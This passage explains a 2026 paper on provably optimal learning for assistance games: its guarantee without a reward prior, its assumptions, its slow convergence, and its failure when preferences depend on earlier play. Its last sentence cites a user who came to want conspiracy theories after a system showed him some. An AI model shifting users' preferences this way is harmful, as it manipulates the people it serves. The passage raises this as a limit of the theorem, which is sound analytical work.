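*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no prior over reward functions. The human's preference can change from round to round, in any sequence fixed before play begins. The assistant doesn't need a list of possible preferences, so there is no risk of omitting the true one. Over many rounds, the average reward that the human and assistant earn together approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

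The assistant doesn't need a prior because it sees the reward after every round. A reward-uncertain agent doesn't see the reward. If Robbie did, Harriet's first bad night would count directly against the noisy hotel. The human also has to follow her half of the algorithm. Each round's reward depends only on that round's actions and her current preference, so the setting excludes irreversible decisions like buying the flat above the nightclub.

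Learning may also be very slow. With ten actions for each player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the basic version's bound gives no guarantee until about 600 million rounds have passed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

The guarantee also fails if preferences can depend on earlier play. In one example with three possible preferences and two human actions, an adversary that chooses preferences based on earlier play can make the pair lose at least a sixth of the maximum reward per round, however long they learn. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone like Bob, who came to want conspiracy theories because the system had shown him some.
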